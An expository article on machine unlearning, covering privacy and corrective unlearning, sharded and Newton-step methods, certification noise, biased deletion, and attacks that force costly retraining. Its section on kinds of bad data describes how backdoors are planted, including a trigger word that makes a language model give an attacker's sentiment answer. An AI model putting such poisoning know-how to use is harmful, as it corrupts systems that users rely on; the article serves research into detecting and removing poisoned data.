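# Machine unlearning under distribution shift and with poisoned or low-quality data

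## What machine unlearning does, and what can be wrong with the data

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain samples. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, credit Cao and Yang with coining the term in 2015. Much of the interest since then comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to demand erasure of their personal data, and California has a similar statute. Deleting a record from a database is not enough, because a model trained on the record may have memorised it. Removing the record's influence from the model is also difficult. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning* that each training update builds on all the updates before it, so the contribution of one sample is mixed into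 all later updates.

Suppose a company has trained a neural network as an image classifier, using 50,000 small photographs split equally into ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. Someone then asks the company to remove 500 of the photographs. These are the forget set, the training samples whose influence has to be removed. The other 49,500 are the retain set. Training a new classifier from scratch on only the retain set produces the retrained model, which is the usual standard of comparison. It can't contain any trace of the forget set because it was never trained on those photographs. The field of machine unlearning exists because retraining is expensive and companies would rather not do it for every request.

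Training starts from random weights and takes samples in random order, so two runs on the same 49,500 photographs produce somewhat different classifiers. The proper test of unlearning therefore compares the range of models it might produce with the range that retraining might produce. The weights of any single model are weak evidence of whether unlearning worked because, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, the same data can produce different weights and different data can produce the same weights.

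The unlearned classifier usually should not fail on the 500 photographs. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, distinguish three cases. If the 500 are a small random sample, the retrained model will get most of them right, because it learned what cats look like from the other cats. If the request covers every cat in the collection, the retrained model will fail on all of them. If the request covers pictures that the original model already got wrong, the result can't be predicted in advance. Low accuracy on the forget set is thus a poor definition of forgetting. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make the same point about language models, where researchers often use "unlearning" to mean training a model to refuse certain questions. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word for removing a precisely specified forget set, with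 the retrained model as the standard of comparison.

Exact unlearning produces the same distribution of models as retraining without the deleted data. It can be done by full retraining or by sharded training, which splits the data beforehand so that a deletion requires retraining on only one piece. Approximate unlearning updates the existing model to bring it close to the retrained one. Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proven bound on how well anyone could tell the two apart.

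### Privacy and correction

People unlearn data for two quite different reasons, and a method that serves one may serve the other badly.

In the privacy case, the 500 photographs are good training data, but their owners want them removed. Removing them will probably make the classifier slightly less accurate, and the company has to accept that. No outsider should be able to work out whether the photographs were ever in the training data. A common check is the membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether a sample was used in training. If the classifier does much worse on the 500 photographs than a retrained model would, an outsider can tell from the unusual errors that they were once included. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore want the error on the forget set to be only as high as retraining would make it.

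Correction deals with data that did harm. For example, the 500 photographs may carry wrong labels, or an attacker may have tampered with them. The company wants the classifier to improve and has no secret to protect. When the aim is to remove a bias, Kurmanji and colleagues seek the largest possible error on the forget set, because its labels are the ones the model should never predict. Bourtoule and colleagues left poisoned data out of their work because their guarantee is far stricter than correction requires.

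Correcting bad data is no easier than honoring a privacy request, because the retrained model may no longer be the right standard of comparison. A privacy request defines its own forget set, so the model retrained without that set is the right target by definition. A company correcting bad data has to find it first. If it has found 100 of the 500 bad photographs, retraining without those 100 will still teach the new classifier the same fault from the other 400. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "corrective unlearning" for removing the harm done by bad training data when only part of that data has been identified. The paper uses α for the share of the bad samples that the developer has found. In the example α is 0.2, and the retrained model is a gold standard only when α is 1.

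### What the methods do to the weights

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training lowers a loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are, by repeatedly computing the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moving the weights the opposite way. Most approximate unlearning methods also use gradients to change the weights.

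The simplest of these methods continues training the model on the retain set alone. It relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to get worse at whatever they no longer train on. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, a 2026 paper, describes this approach as indirect, with performance on the forget set declining over time as a side effect.

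Gradient ascent is a more direct method that updates the model to raise its loss on the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the rationale: the original training lowered the loss on the forget and retain sets together, so raising it on the forget set should roughly reverse that set's effect on the model. But the two sets overlap in what they teach the model, so raising the loss on 500 photographs that include cats tends to raise it on other cats too. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) attributes the method's failures to this statistical dependence. Practitioners often take smaller steps on the forget set and mix in ordinary training on the retain set.

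Teacher-student methods keep a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and train a second model, the student, against it. In SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher. For each photograph, the method measures how far the student's predicted probabilities are from the teacher's. It alternates between passes over the forget set, which increase that distance, and passes over the retain set, which reduce it and also train the student on the true labels. The passes alternate because doing both at once made the loss oscillate. A few extra retain passes at the end repair unintended damage from the forget passes. An optional privacy step rewinds the student to an earlier saved version whose error on the forget set is just high enough.

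Damping leaves most of the network unchanged. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) is based on the idea that some weights specialise in a few memorised samples while others carry general knowledge, such as what a face looks like. Its method, SSD, estimates how much each weight matters to the forget set and to the training data as a whole. If a weight matters disproportionately to the forget set, SSD shrinks it towards zero without further training, and the greater the disproportion, the more it shrinks the weight.

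A Newton step tries to jump straight to the retrained model. Write $w^*$ for the weights of the original model, $L_R$ for the loss on the retain set, and $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around $w^*$. The new weights are

$$\tilde{w} = w^* - H^{-1}\,\nabla L_R(w^*).$$

At $w^*$ the loss gradients from all 50,000 photographs sum to zero, which is why training stopped there. Without the 500, the remaining gradients sum to the negative of the missing photographs' total gradient. The step approximates the remaining loss as quadratic and moves to the minimum of that approximation. For least-squares regression the loss is exactly quadratic, so the step lands exactly on the retrained model. For other losses it misses slightly, and the error can leak information. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning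 Models*, give the example of a weight that would be zero if one particular sample had never been in the data. If the update leaves that weight tiny but not zero, the weight still reveals that the sample was there. They mask the error with random noise, which they add to the loss during the original training.

### Kinds of bad data

A poisoned sample is one that someone has deliberately altered to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker usually alters only a small fraction of the data, and the type of alteration depends on the attacker's goal.

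A backdoor links a pattern in the input, called a trigger, to an output the attacker has chosen. Goel and colleagues take some training pictures, turn 0.3% of each picture's pixels white in the bottom-right corner (about three pixels in a 32-by-32 image), and relabel those pictures as class zero. The trained classifier handles ordinary pictures normally but tends to put any picture with the white pixels into class zero. For text, Pawelczyk and colleagues alter training prompts that contain a trigger word, such as "Disney", so that a language model judging sentiment gives the attacker's answer whenever the word appears.

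Targeted poison needs no trigger and aims at particular inputs that the attacker has picked in advance. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, mention a face-recognition system that misidentifies one person. They count backdoors as a special case of targeted poison, but it is more convenient to treat the two separately. In the image attack that Pawelczyk and colleagues use, the attacker slightly changes the pixels of various training pictures and leaves their labels alone, so each picture looks slightly grainy but still has the right label. Together, the changes push a model trained on them towards the wrong answer on the target.

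Indiscriminate poison is meant to make the model worse at everything. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' method, the attacker first chooses weights that give a bad model, then computes changes to the training images that make the gradient zero at those weights. Training can then stop there, because a zero gradient produces no further updates.

Label noise means wrong labels, usually with no attacker involved. It can be random, as when an annotator accidentally clicks the wrong class on one photograph in fifty. It can also be systematic. For example, annotators may misread the guidelines for telling two classes apart, so that all the errors are between those two classes. Goel and colleagues imitate systematic noise by swapping the labels on half of the cats and half of the dogs in their training data. A picture of a cat is then as likely to be labeled "dog" as "cat", so the labels carry no information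 about which of the two animals a picture shows. The same number of errors scattered over ten classes would do less harm to any one of them.

Other samples are incomplete or garbled, such as a photograph that only half downloaded or a medical record without its dosage field, though their labels may be correct. Pawelczyk and colleagues created a similar defect under controlled conditions by adding random noise, too faint to see, to the pixels of some training pictures. The noise has little effect on accuracy because it contains no signal for the model to learn, but a simple calculation can still detect its trace in the trained model. Data can also go out of date, which Liu and colleagues count as a reason to unlearn in fields such as healthcare and navigation.

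### Three meanings of distribution shift

A distribution, loosely, is how often each kind of sample appears. Papers on unlearning use "distribution shift", or a similar term, for three situations.

The forget set may consist of samples unlike the rest of the training data, such as 500 pencil sketches in a collection that otherwise holds only photographs. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) calls these samples out-of-distribution forget data.

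Removal may skew the remaining data by taking more from some parts than from others. Guo and Cao (2026) study this problem, called biased deletion, in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*. If all 500 of the withdrawn photographs are of cats, the collection loses 10% of its cat photographs but 1% of its photographs overall, and cats fall from 10% of the data to about 9.1%.

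Inputs to the model after unlearning may also differ from the samples used to unlearn. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) studies photographs from the forget set with imperceptible changes to their pixels. An unlearned model may still classify these photographs correctly where a retrained one fails. With language models, someone may ask for the supposedly forgotten fact in different words or, as in the tests in *OFMU* (2025), in a second language.

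These can occur separately. The 500 withdrawn cat photographs may all be typical, in which case removing them changes only the proportions. A single pencil sketch is a very unusual sample, but removing it barely changes the proportions. A method that handles one situation may therefore be useless in another, so it helps to check which one an author means.

### What ordinary unlearning assumes about its forget set

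Behind most of the methods above lies a rather optimistic picture of the list of samples that somebody hands to the developer.

Unlearning methods assume that the list of data to forget is complete. Further training on the retain set, and the SCRUB passes that pull the student back towards the teacher on that set, make sense only if the retain set is clean. If 400 bad photographs are still in it, both procedures keep training the fault into the model. Privacy law avoids this problem because the deletion request determines what is on the list, but no such request identifies the data an attacker has poisoned.

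The list of samples to forget is also assumed to name the samples responsible, and the model is assumed to have learned from them roughly what they appear to show. Mislabelled data can break this assumption, because a search for errors may flag good samples along with bad ones. Poisoned data breaks it more thoroughly. A picture of a truck with three white pixels in the corner and the label "class zero" looks like a single labelling mistake, but it affects how the model classifies every future picture with those pixels. An unlearning method can raise the loss on that truck arbitrarily high and still leave the backdoor working.

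Finally, the samples to be forgotten are supposed to be typical, and few enough that removing them changes little. Guo and Cao find that certified methods which use a Newton step implicitly assume a forget set drawn at random from the same distribution as the rest of the data. Kurmanji and colleagues suspect a similar weakness in several uncertified approximate methods, which assume that the ideal weights are close to the original ones. That assumption is reasonable for 500 ordinary photographs out of 50,000, but the retrained model's weights may be much further from the original ones if the forget set is the sketches or every cat in the collection.

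## The cost of retraining, and why unusual samples can bring it back

Retraining a model from scratch takes roughly as much computation as the original training, however few samples the developer removes. A company that receives one deletion request a day would have to retrain its photograph classifier every day. Bourtoule and colleagues note that there is no general way to run training backwards. Developers can therefore restore the weights from before the model trained on a particular photograph only if they saved those weights. Every alternative to retraining has its own drawbacks, and for some methods their severity depends heavily on which samples have to be removed.

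### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues' method is called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer splits the training data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each, without sharing information between models. To classify a new picture, the system runs all the models and combines their answers. If the company splits its 50,000 photographs into ten shards of 5,000, removing one photograph means retraining one model on 4,999 photographs, about a tenth of the work of full retraining. The expected speed-up for a single deletion request equals the number of shards.

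Slicing saves more time within a shard. The developer divides each shard into, say, five slices of 1,000 photographs, trains on the first slice, saves the weights, then adds the next slice and repeats. If the unwanted photograph is in the fourth slice, the developer resumes training from the weights saved after the third. Those weights never depended on the photograph, so the result is exact unlearning.

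With ten shards of five slices each, the company has to store fifty sets of weights. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data, so it may be weaker. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), SISA keeps its accuracy on simple tasks, but complex ones require additional techniques such as transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on other data. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that the speed-up also shrinks when requests affect several shards at once. If the company has to remove 500 random photographs together, every shard will almost certainly lose some, including some from its first slice, and the company will have to retrain everything.

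The guarantee also depends on how people choose their deletions. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that it holds when people don't base their requests on models the developer has already published. To cover requests that are based on those models, the paper changes the sharding so that the developer draws each shard independently of the others.

SISA has an advantage over methods that update a finished model, because the time it takes to remove a sample doesn't depend on what the sample looks like. A pencil sketch and an ordinary photograph in the same slice take equally long to remove, because training resumes from weights trained without either of them.

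Some storage seems unavoidable. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that unlearning is sometimes impossible for a developer who has kept only the trained model and the forget set. Two training sets can contain the same forget set and produce the same model, yet produce very different models when retrained without it. For example, if the "model" is the median of its data, the sets {0, 5, 10} and {4, 5, 10} both give 5. Without the 10, their medians are 2.5 and 4.5, and a developer who knows only the model (5) and the forget set (10) can't tell which answer is right.

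### Second-order updates

A Newton step doesn't require shards, but it requires the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every weight in the model. Allouah and colleagues report that the version Sekhari and colleagues published in 2021 has a running time of order $nd^2 + d^{2.38}$ and uses memory of order $d^2$, for $n$ samples and $d$ weights. The first term comes from summing a $d$-by-$d$ matrix over all the samples, and the second from inverting it. For a classifier with ten million weights, the matrix would have $10^{14}$ entries and take up about 400 terabytes at four bytes per entry.

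The developer can do part of this work during training. The time for the unlearning step then no longer depends on $n$, but it still grows at least as fast as $d^2$. Gradient descent needs much less computation and memory, taking time of order $nd$ for each pass over the data and memory of order $d$.

### How many samples a method can remove

The basic method that Allouah and colleagues analyse uses gradient descent for both training and unlearning. The developer first trains until the weights are very close to the optimum, where the loss is lowest. When a deletion request comes in, the developer continues training from those weights on the retain set. This takes less computation than full retraining only because it starts from the trained weights rather than from scratch. Once the weights are close to the new optimum, the developer adds random noise to hide the small error that remains.

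To compare this method with others, they use deletion capacity, which has two versions. Utility deletion capacity is the largest number of samples a method can remove while keeping the model's extra error on new data below a set limit. Computational deletion capacity is the largest number it can remove within a given time. Either is easy to maximise alone, because retraining preserves accuracy if time doesn't matter, and a model that ignores its training data never needs to unlearn anything. The time budget includes the original training, since otherwise a developer could train a model for every possible subset in advance and "unlearn" by looking up the right one.

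If the extra error can be at most $\eta$, gradient descent has a utility deletion capacity of order $n\sqrt{\eta}$ for samples that resemble the rest. No method can do better than that order, and it doesn't depend on the number of weights, $d$. With $\eta = 0.01$, the capacity is about a tenth of the data, up to a constant factor. The best earlier guarantee, for the Newton step, shrinks in proportion to $1/d^{1/4}$.

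Differential privacy does worse still, because its capacity shrinks with $\sqrt{d}$. It adds enough noise during training that no single sample can matter much, so a developer can ignore deletion requests and still meet the definition of approximate unlearning. Allouah and colleagues also compared differentially private training with their own method on a regression task, removing 20 random samples out of 10,000. The error of differentially private training grew almost in proportion to the number of weights, while the error of their method stayed flat.

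Typical samples are cheap to remove because the old and new optima lie close together. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, give a bound that makes the reason easy to see. With the usual squared penalty on large weights, the distance between the two optima is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{\mu}\,\pi.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of the data the developer removes and $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty. The last factor, $\pi$, is the size of the gradient on the forget set, including the penalty, at the retrained model's weights. Doikov and Koloskova interpret it as the retrained model's prediction error on the removed samples. If the developer removes 500 random photographs out of 50,000, $\gamma$ is 0.01. The retrained model will still classify most of those photographs correctly, so $\pi$ is also small.

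### One sample far from the rest

A very small $\gamma$ helps little if $\pi$ is very large. Allouah and colleagues use nothing more complicated than an average to prove that, with a squared loss, a single forget sample can put the starting point of unlearning at any distance from the new optimum.

Suppose the model is one number, $w$, and the loss on a data point $z$ is $(w-z)^2/2$. The total loss is lowest at the mean of the data. If 99 of 100 points average 0 and the last one is 1,000, the trained model is $w = 10$. Removing the outlier moves the optimum to 0, a distance of 10. The bound gives exactly this distance, with $\gamma = 0.01$, $\pi = 1{,}000$ and $\mu = 1$.

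Now suppose each step of gradient descent cuts the remaining error by a tenth, and the developer wants to finish within 0.01 of the optimum. Starting from 10, the error after $k$ steps is $10 \times 0.9^k$, which first falls below 0.01 at step 66. A fresh guess at a distance of 1 gets there in 44 steps. Unlearning one sample takes half as long again as starting over. (Nobody would compute a mean this way, but most models have no direct formula and do require a step-by-step descent.)

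Moving the outlier ten times further away adds only about 22 steps, so an outlier at 1,000,000 would need 132. The comparison also depends on the fresh guess, since a guess at a distance of 10 would have no advantage. The theory is about the worst case, and for any starting point the developer would use for retraining, an extreme enough outlier makes unlearning slower. The guaranteed computational deletion capacity is therefore zero.

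That conclusion changes if there is a limit $R$ on how strongly any one sample can pull on the weights. Removing $f$ samples then moves the optimum by at most $2Rf/(\mu n)$, however unusual they are. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, has such a limit when its inputs are bounded in size. But Allouah and colleagues point out that assuming a limit excludes ordinary least-squares regression, where a point's pull grows with its distance, and that in other cases $R$ may be too large for the bound to be useful.

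### Forcing a company to retrain

Even with logistic regression, an attacker who deliberately chooses unusual samples can make deletion requests require more computation. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) show this in *Hard to Forget* by attacking the certified Newton-step method of Guo, Goldstein and colleagues.

The noise can mask only a limited amount of error from the updates, so the method keeps a running upper bound on the accumulated error. Every removal raises this bound, and updates that change the weights more raise it more. Once the bound passes a threshold, the company has to retrain from scratch, which resets the bound to zero. With ordinary data, the company can make many fast updates between retrainings. Guo and colleagues reported that one retraining takes about a thousand times as long as an update.

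The attacker uses a few user accounts to contribute samples with slightly altered features and unchanged labels, lets the company train on them, and then asks for the samples to be deleted one at a time. The attacker chooses the alterations that will add most to the error bound when the company removes the samples. In practice this means making the weights move as far as possible, which is also what slows gradient descent in the example of the mean. Marchant and colleagues tried a simplified attack that considers only the size of this movement and ignores the poison's effect on training. It forced a retraining after about 8 requests, compared with 7 for the full version, and took less than a quarter of the time to compute.

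They tested the attack on handwritten digits (MNIST), a version of MNIST with only the digits 3 and 8, pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and readings from phone sensors. The table gives the average number of requests the company could handle before its first retraining.

| Dataset | Ordinary samples | Poisoned samples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 71.6 | 18.5 | 74% |
| MNIST, 3 and 8 only | 132 | 8.15 | 94% |
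| Fashion-MNIST | 119 | 38.9 | 67% |
| Phone sensors | 42.2 | 8.95 | 79% |

The poison made up less than 1% of the training data in each case, and accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points, so a company watching only accuracy would not notice the attack. The attacker also didn't need the company's data. Poison built from similar data forced a retraining on MNIST after 19.0 requests, almost the same number as with full access.

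The amount of computation still saved depends on the settings. In a longer test on the digits 3 and 8, with 500 poisoned deletion requests, 7.7% of requests triggered a retraining, compared with 0.66% for ordinary data. If a retraining takes as much computation as 1,000 updates, the average poisoned request takes as much as 78 updates, compared with 8 for an ordinary one. That is still about one-thirteenth of the computation needed to retrain for every request. With less noise and a weaker penalty, however, the first poisoned request triggered a retraining.

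More noise and a stronger penalty make the attack less effective but also make the classifier less accurate. At the strongest settings, the company could handle 512 poisoned requests before retraining, and the classifier was right 92.6% of the time, compared with 96.8% at the most accurate settings. Another possible defence is to filter out samples with a large influence, but Marchant and colleagues doubt that this would remove only poisoned samples, because some good samples have a large influence too.

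*A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes this weakness as a general risk of approximate methods that retrain when their error passes a threshold. Methods that compute the exact answer directly, as some do for linear regression, avoid it because they take the same time for any sample.

### Training with trimmed gradients

Allouah and colleagues propose to stop outliers from pulling the model away during training. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradients of all $n$ samples at every step. Their robust version uses a coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which discards the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest of the $n$ gradient values for each weight and averages the rest. The developer sets $f$ to the number of samples that may later have to be deleted. When a deletion request arrives, the developer runs ordinary gradient descent on the retain set, starting from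 the robustly trained model, and adds noise as before.

In the example of the mean, suppose that $f = 1$ and that the 99 retained points lie between −1 and 1, with only one at −1. Trimming discards the outlier and the point at −1. The remaining 98 points add up to 1, so their average is about 0.01. Training now ends at 0.01 instead of 10, and one step of unlearning is enough. The result would be the same if the outlier were at 1,000,000 instead of 1,000.

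The general theorem puts the unlearning time at order

$$nd\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{d}{\eta\,\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{f}{n}\cdot E\right).$$

$\varepsilon$ sets how closely the unlearned model must match the retrained one, and smaller values require a closer match. $E$ is the average squared gradient of the retained samples at their own optimum, and it is small when one model fits all of them well. The formula depends on the number of forget samples but not on their characteristics. Allouah and colleagues describe this as the first theoretical guarantee against slow-down attacks.

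The theorem has two main conditions. First, the loss on every sample must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at no less than some minimum rate, like a bowl with a single lowest point. There must also be a maximum rate. Second, the forget set can't be too large. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of the maximum curvature to the minimum, the theorem requires

$$\frac{f}{n} \le \min\left\{\frac{1}{3},\ \frac{12}{5(\kappa-1)}\right\}.$$

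For $\kappa = 100$ this allows about 2.4% of the data, or 1,200 of the 50,000 photographs. The printed proof seems to work only for a much smaller share, because one of its steps requires $(6f/n)(2\kappa - 1) \le 1/2$. For the same $\kappa$, that allows about 0.04%, or about 20 photographs. The permitted share still doesn't shrink as the dataset or the model grows, but the constant in the theorem looks too generous.

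The experiments are more encouraging than the constant. Allouah and colleagues created a regression task with 1,000 samples and 100 features, and turned 1, 100 or 450 of the samples into outliers by shifting their labels by 1,000. Unlearning from an ordinary model could take ten times as many steps as unlearning from a robustly trained one, with the same amount of computation per step. They found the same pattern on 16,512 records of California house prices. Unlearning slowed down for both models as the forget set grew, but less for the robust one. The theorem's limit is a third of the samples, so its guarantee does not cover the experiment that forgot 450 of 1,000. The outliers were also rather crude, and a careful attacker would probably choose ones that are harder to trim.

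A practical drawback is that the developer has to use the method before anyone asks for a deletion. A company that trained its classifier in the ordinary way would have to retrain it to benefit, which is the expense it was trying to avoid. The developer also has to guess $f$ in advance. If the guess is too low, some outliers get through, and if it is too high, trimming discards more good information than necessary.

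Trimming doesn't distinguish bad samples from rare ones. Suppose 95 points lie at 0 and 5 genuine points lie at 20, so the mean is 1. With $f$ set to 5, trimming removes all five genuine points and five of the zeros, and the trained model is 0. In a medical dataset, those five points might be the patients with an unusual disease. Unlearning brings them back because it descends on the full retain set, but until the first deletion request, people are using a model that leaves them out. Rare samples also make $E$ larger, so the theorem's speed guarantee is weaker for varied data, where such samples are common.

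The proof doesn't cover deep networks. Their loss has many low points, so there is no single optimum for the old and new models to share. The algorithm also uses the gradient of every sample at every step, while neural networks usually train on small random batches. Allouah and colleagues list more complex models as future work.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Doikov and Koloskova accept that the old optimum may be far from the new one and try to cover the distance faster. Their method takes repeated Newton steps, keeps the steps short while the gradient is large, and adds noise at the end. With the squared penalty, the number of steps grows roughly as

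$$M\sqrt{\frac{\gamma\,\pi}{\mu}}$$

plus a logarithmic term, with $\pi$ now measured at the original model. $M$ is a measure of how far the loss is from quadratic. It is 0 for squared loss, so the outlier in the example of the mean does hardly any harm. For logistic regression $M$ is 1, and unusual samples still cost extra steps.

A more precise answer takes little extra computation, since the precision appears only in the logarithm. But the rates are proven only for linear models, and every step uses a $d$-by-$d$ matrix, which brings back the memory problem. Guo and Cao also build on Newton steps to handle biased deletion.

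Neural networks need a different approach. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) combine clipping, which limits the size of a vector, with enough random noise to hide the forget set's remaining influence. Their guarantee holds for any forget set, including one full of outliers.

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) suggests an answer with a thought experiment. Suppose an unlearning procedure is guaranteed to work on any starting model in a fixed number of steps. If a developer started it from weights that contain no useful information, it would still have to produce a model nearly as good as a retrained one, in effect training it from scratch. The procedure therefore can't take many fewer steps than retraining, assuming that training to a very slightly lower standard takes about as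 long as training to the full one. The paper calls this a structural tension and doesn't claim to prove that low-compute unlearning is impossible.

A procedure can escape this argument by taking fewer steps when the starting point is good, but its running time then depends on the data, and Marchant and colleagues exploit that dependence. A developer can stop an attacker from driving up the number of steps by fixing it, but every request then takes as many steps as the worst case. Sharded training avoids this choice because the amount of retraining depends only on where the samples are stored. However, an attacker with accounts spread over all the shards could still force every model to retrain by deleting all of their samples at once.

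## When deletions change the distribution of the remaining data

Allouah and colleagues proved that a single outlier can make unlearning slower than retraining. Deleting ordinary samples can also cause trouble if most of them come from the same part of the data. Suppose a company has to delete 500 photographs from a collection of 10,000, divided equally into ten classes. If the 500 are a random sample, each class loses about 50 photographs and keeps about a 10% share. If they are all cats, the share of cats falls to 5.3% (500 of the remaining 9,500), and every other class rises to 10.5%. According to Guo and Cao, such a shift occurs when some part of the data loses a different fraction of its samples than the dataset as a whole. In this example, the cat class loses 50% of its photographs, while the whole dataset loses 5%.

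Real deletion requests are unlikely to be random. Guo and Cao expect them to cluster by user group, for example when a privacy law covers the residents of one jurisdiction, and by topic or class, when people want sensitive material removed. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, add that people coordinate their requests, giving as one example a guild of romance authors that votes on whether to have all its members' novels removed from a language model. In fairness research, which looks at demographic groups, *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023) compares random deletions with deletions from only the racial minority or only the majority in a dataset. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) makes a similar comparison with privileged and unprivileged groups. All of these experiments simulate the requests, so we can still only guess how biased real ones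 would be.

Cianfarani and Cohen measured how much accuracy can depend on which samples are deleted. They trained image classifiers on 25,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, and removed 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000, retraining from scratch each time. After random deletions, accuracy was 83.2%. They then ranked the photographs by an approximate Shapley value, which scores how much a sample adds to accuracy on average across many possible training sets. Deleting the most valuable photographs first reduced accuracy to 81.6%. When they recalculated the scores after every batch, it fell to 62.7%. Ordinary users couldn't do this, because the calculation requires the whole training set, but the result suggests how much damage a coordinated campaign could do.

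Retraining is exact, so all of that lost accuracy comes from the missing data. A good unlearning method should lose it too. With the most valuable photographs deleted first and no recalculation, SCRUB (the teacher-student method) showed no apparent drop in accuracy after 9,000 deletions. Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that some approximate methods, such as SCRUB, may be more resistant to strategic requests. But if the retrained model is the standard, a model that stays accurate while the retrained one gets worse has missed its target. (Some of the difference may come from the extra training that SCRUB gives the model.)

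### The certificate and its noise

Certified unlearning puts a number on how far the result may differ from the retrained model. Let $U$ be the weights of the unlearned model and $V$ those of the retrained model, both random. The method satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified unlearning if, for every set $T$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[U \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[V \in T] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[V \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U \in T] + \delta.$$

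With $\varepsilon = 1$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7. If 1% of retrained models have weights in $T$, then at most about 2.7% of unlearned models can, plus a small allowance $\delta$. This makes it hard to tell with much confidence whether a given model was retrained or unlearned.

Developers usually meet this condition by adding noise. Suppose an update produces the weights $\tilde{w}$, and the developer can prove that they lie within a distance $\Delta$ of the retrained weights $\hat{w}$. The developer adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation

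$$\sigma \ge \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the square root is about 4.8, so $\sigma$ is about $4.8\Delta$. A bound ten times looser requires ten times the noise, even if the unlearned model is just as close to the retrained one. With a million weights, the noise vector has a length of about $1{,}000\sigma$, or 4,800 times the distance it is supposed to hide. The developer therefore has to prove a very small bound $\Delta$ without knowing $\hat{w}$, because finding $\hat{w}$ would require retraining.

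In *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) state the formula for $\varepsilon$ up to 1 and add the same noise to the retrained model as to the unlearned one. Guo and Cao's definition adds noise only to the unlearned model, which makes the two models easy to tell apart. The formula also covers only a single release. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that when a company releases a new model after each request, the guarantee must account for the number of requests and how people choose them.

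### Why one Newton step falls short

The Newton step from the first section approximates the loss on the remaining data with a quadratic and moves to its minimum. The approximation is good near the original weights and gets worse further away.

A classifier with a single weight shows the problem. Suppose it ignores the pixels and gives every photograph the same probability of being a cat, $1/(1+e^{-w})$. Training on the 10,000 photographs gives $w = -2.20$, which corresponds to 10%. After the company deletes 500 cats, retraining would give $w = -2.89$, or 5.3%. At the original weight, the gradient on the retain set is $0.100 - 0.053 = 0.047$ and the curvature is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. The Newton step therefore moves the weight by $-0.047/0.09 = -0.53$, to $-2.72$, which corresponds to 6.2% instead of 5.3%.

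If the company deletes 900 of the 1,000 cat photographs, the right answer is 1.1%, but the Newton step gives 4.0%. The weight has to move 3.3 times as far as before, and its remaining error after the step is almost eight times as large. If the deleted photographs had been a random sample, the share of cats would have stayed close to 10% and the weight would hardly have needed to move.

Guo and Cao give the general version. Let $M$ be a limit on how fast the curvature can change as the weights move. The quadratic approximation then misjudges the gradient at the retrained weights by at most

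$$\frac{M}{2}\,\lVert \hat{w} - w^* \rVert^2,$$

where $w^*$ is the original model. Biased deletion increases the distance, and the error limit grows with its square. $M$ is also a problem. It has to hold everywhere between $w^*$ and $\hat{w}$, and the developer doesn't know where $\hat{w}$ is. In a neural network the curvature can vary sharply, so the only safe choice is a global constant large enough for the worst region. The developer then has to add noise for conditions that the update may never encounter.

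Part of this noise is avoidable, at least for convex losses. Heinzler and colleagues point out that the certificate compares two models with the same retain set. It has to hide what the company removed, but not what remains. The developer can therefore calculate the noise for the actual retain set instead of the worst possible dataset. For a Newton step that removes $m$ samples and keeps $n$, their bound is

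$$\Delta = \frac{m^2 G^2 M}{2n^2\lambda_R^3}.$$

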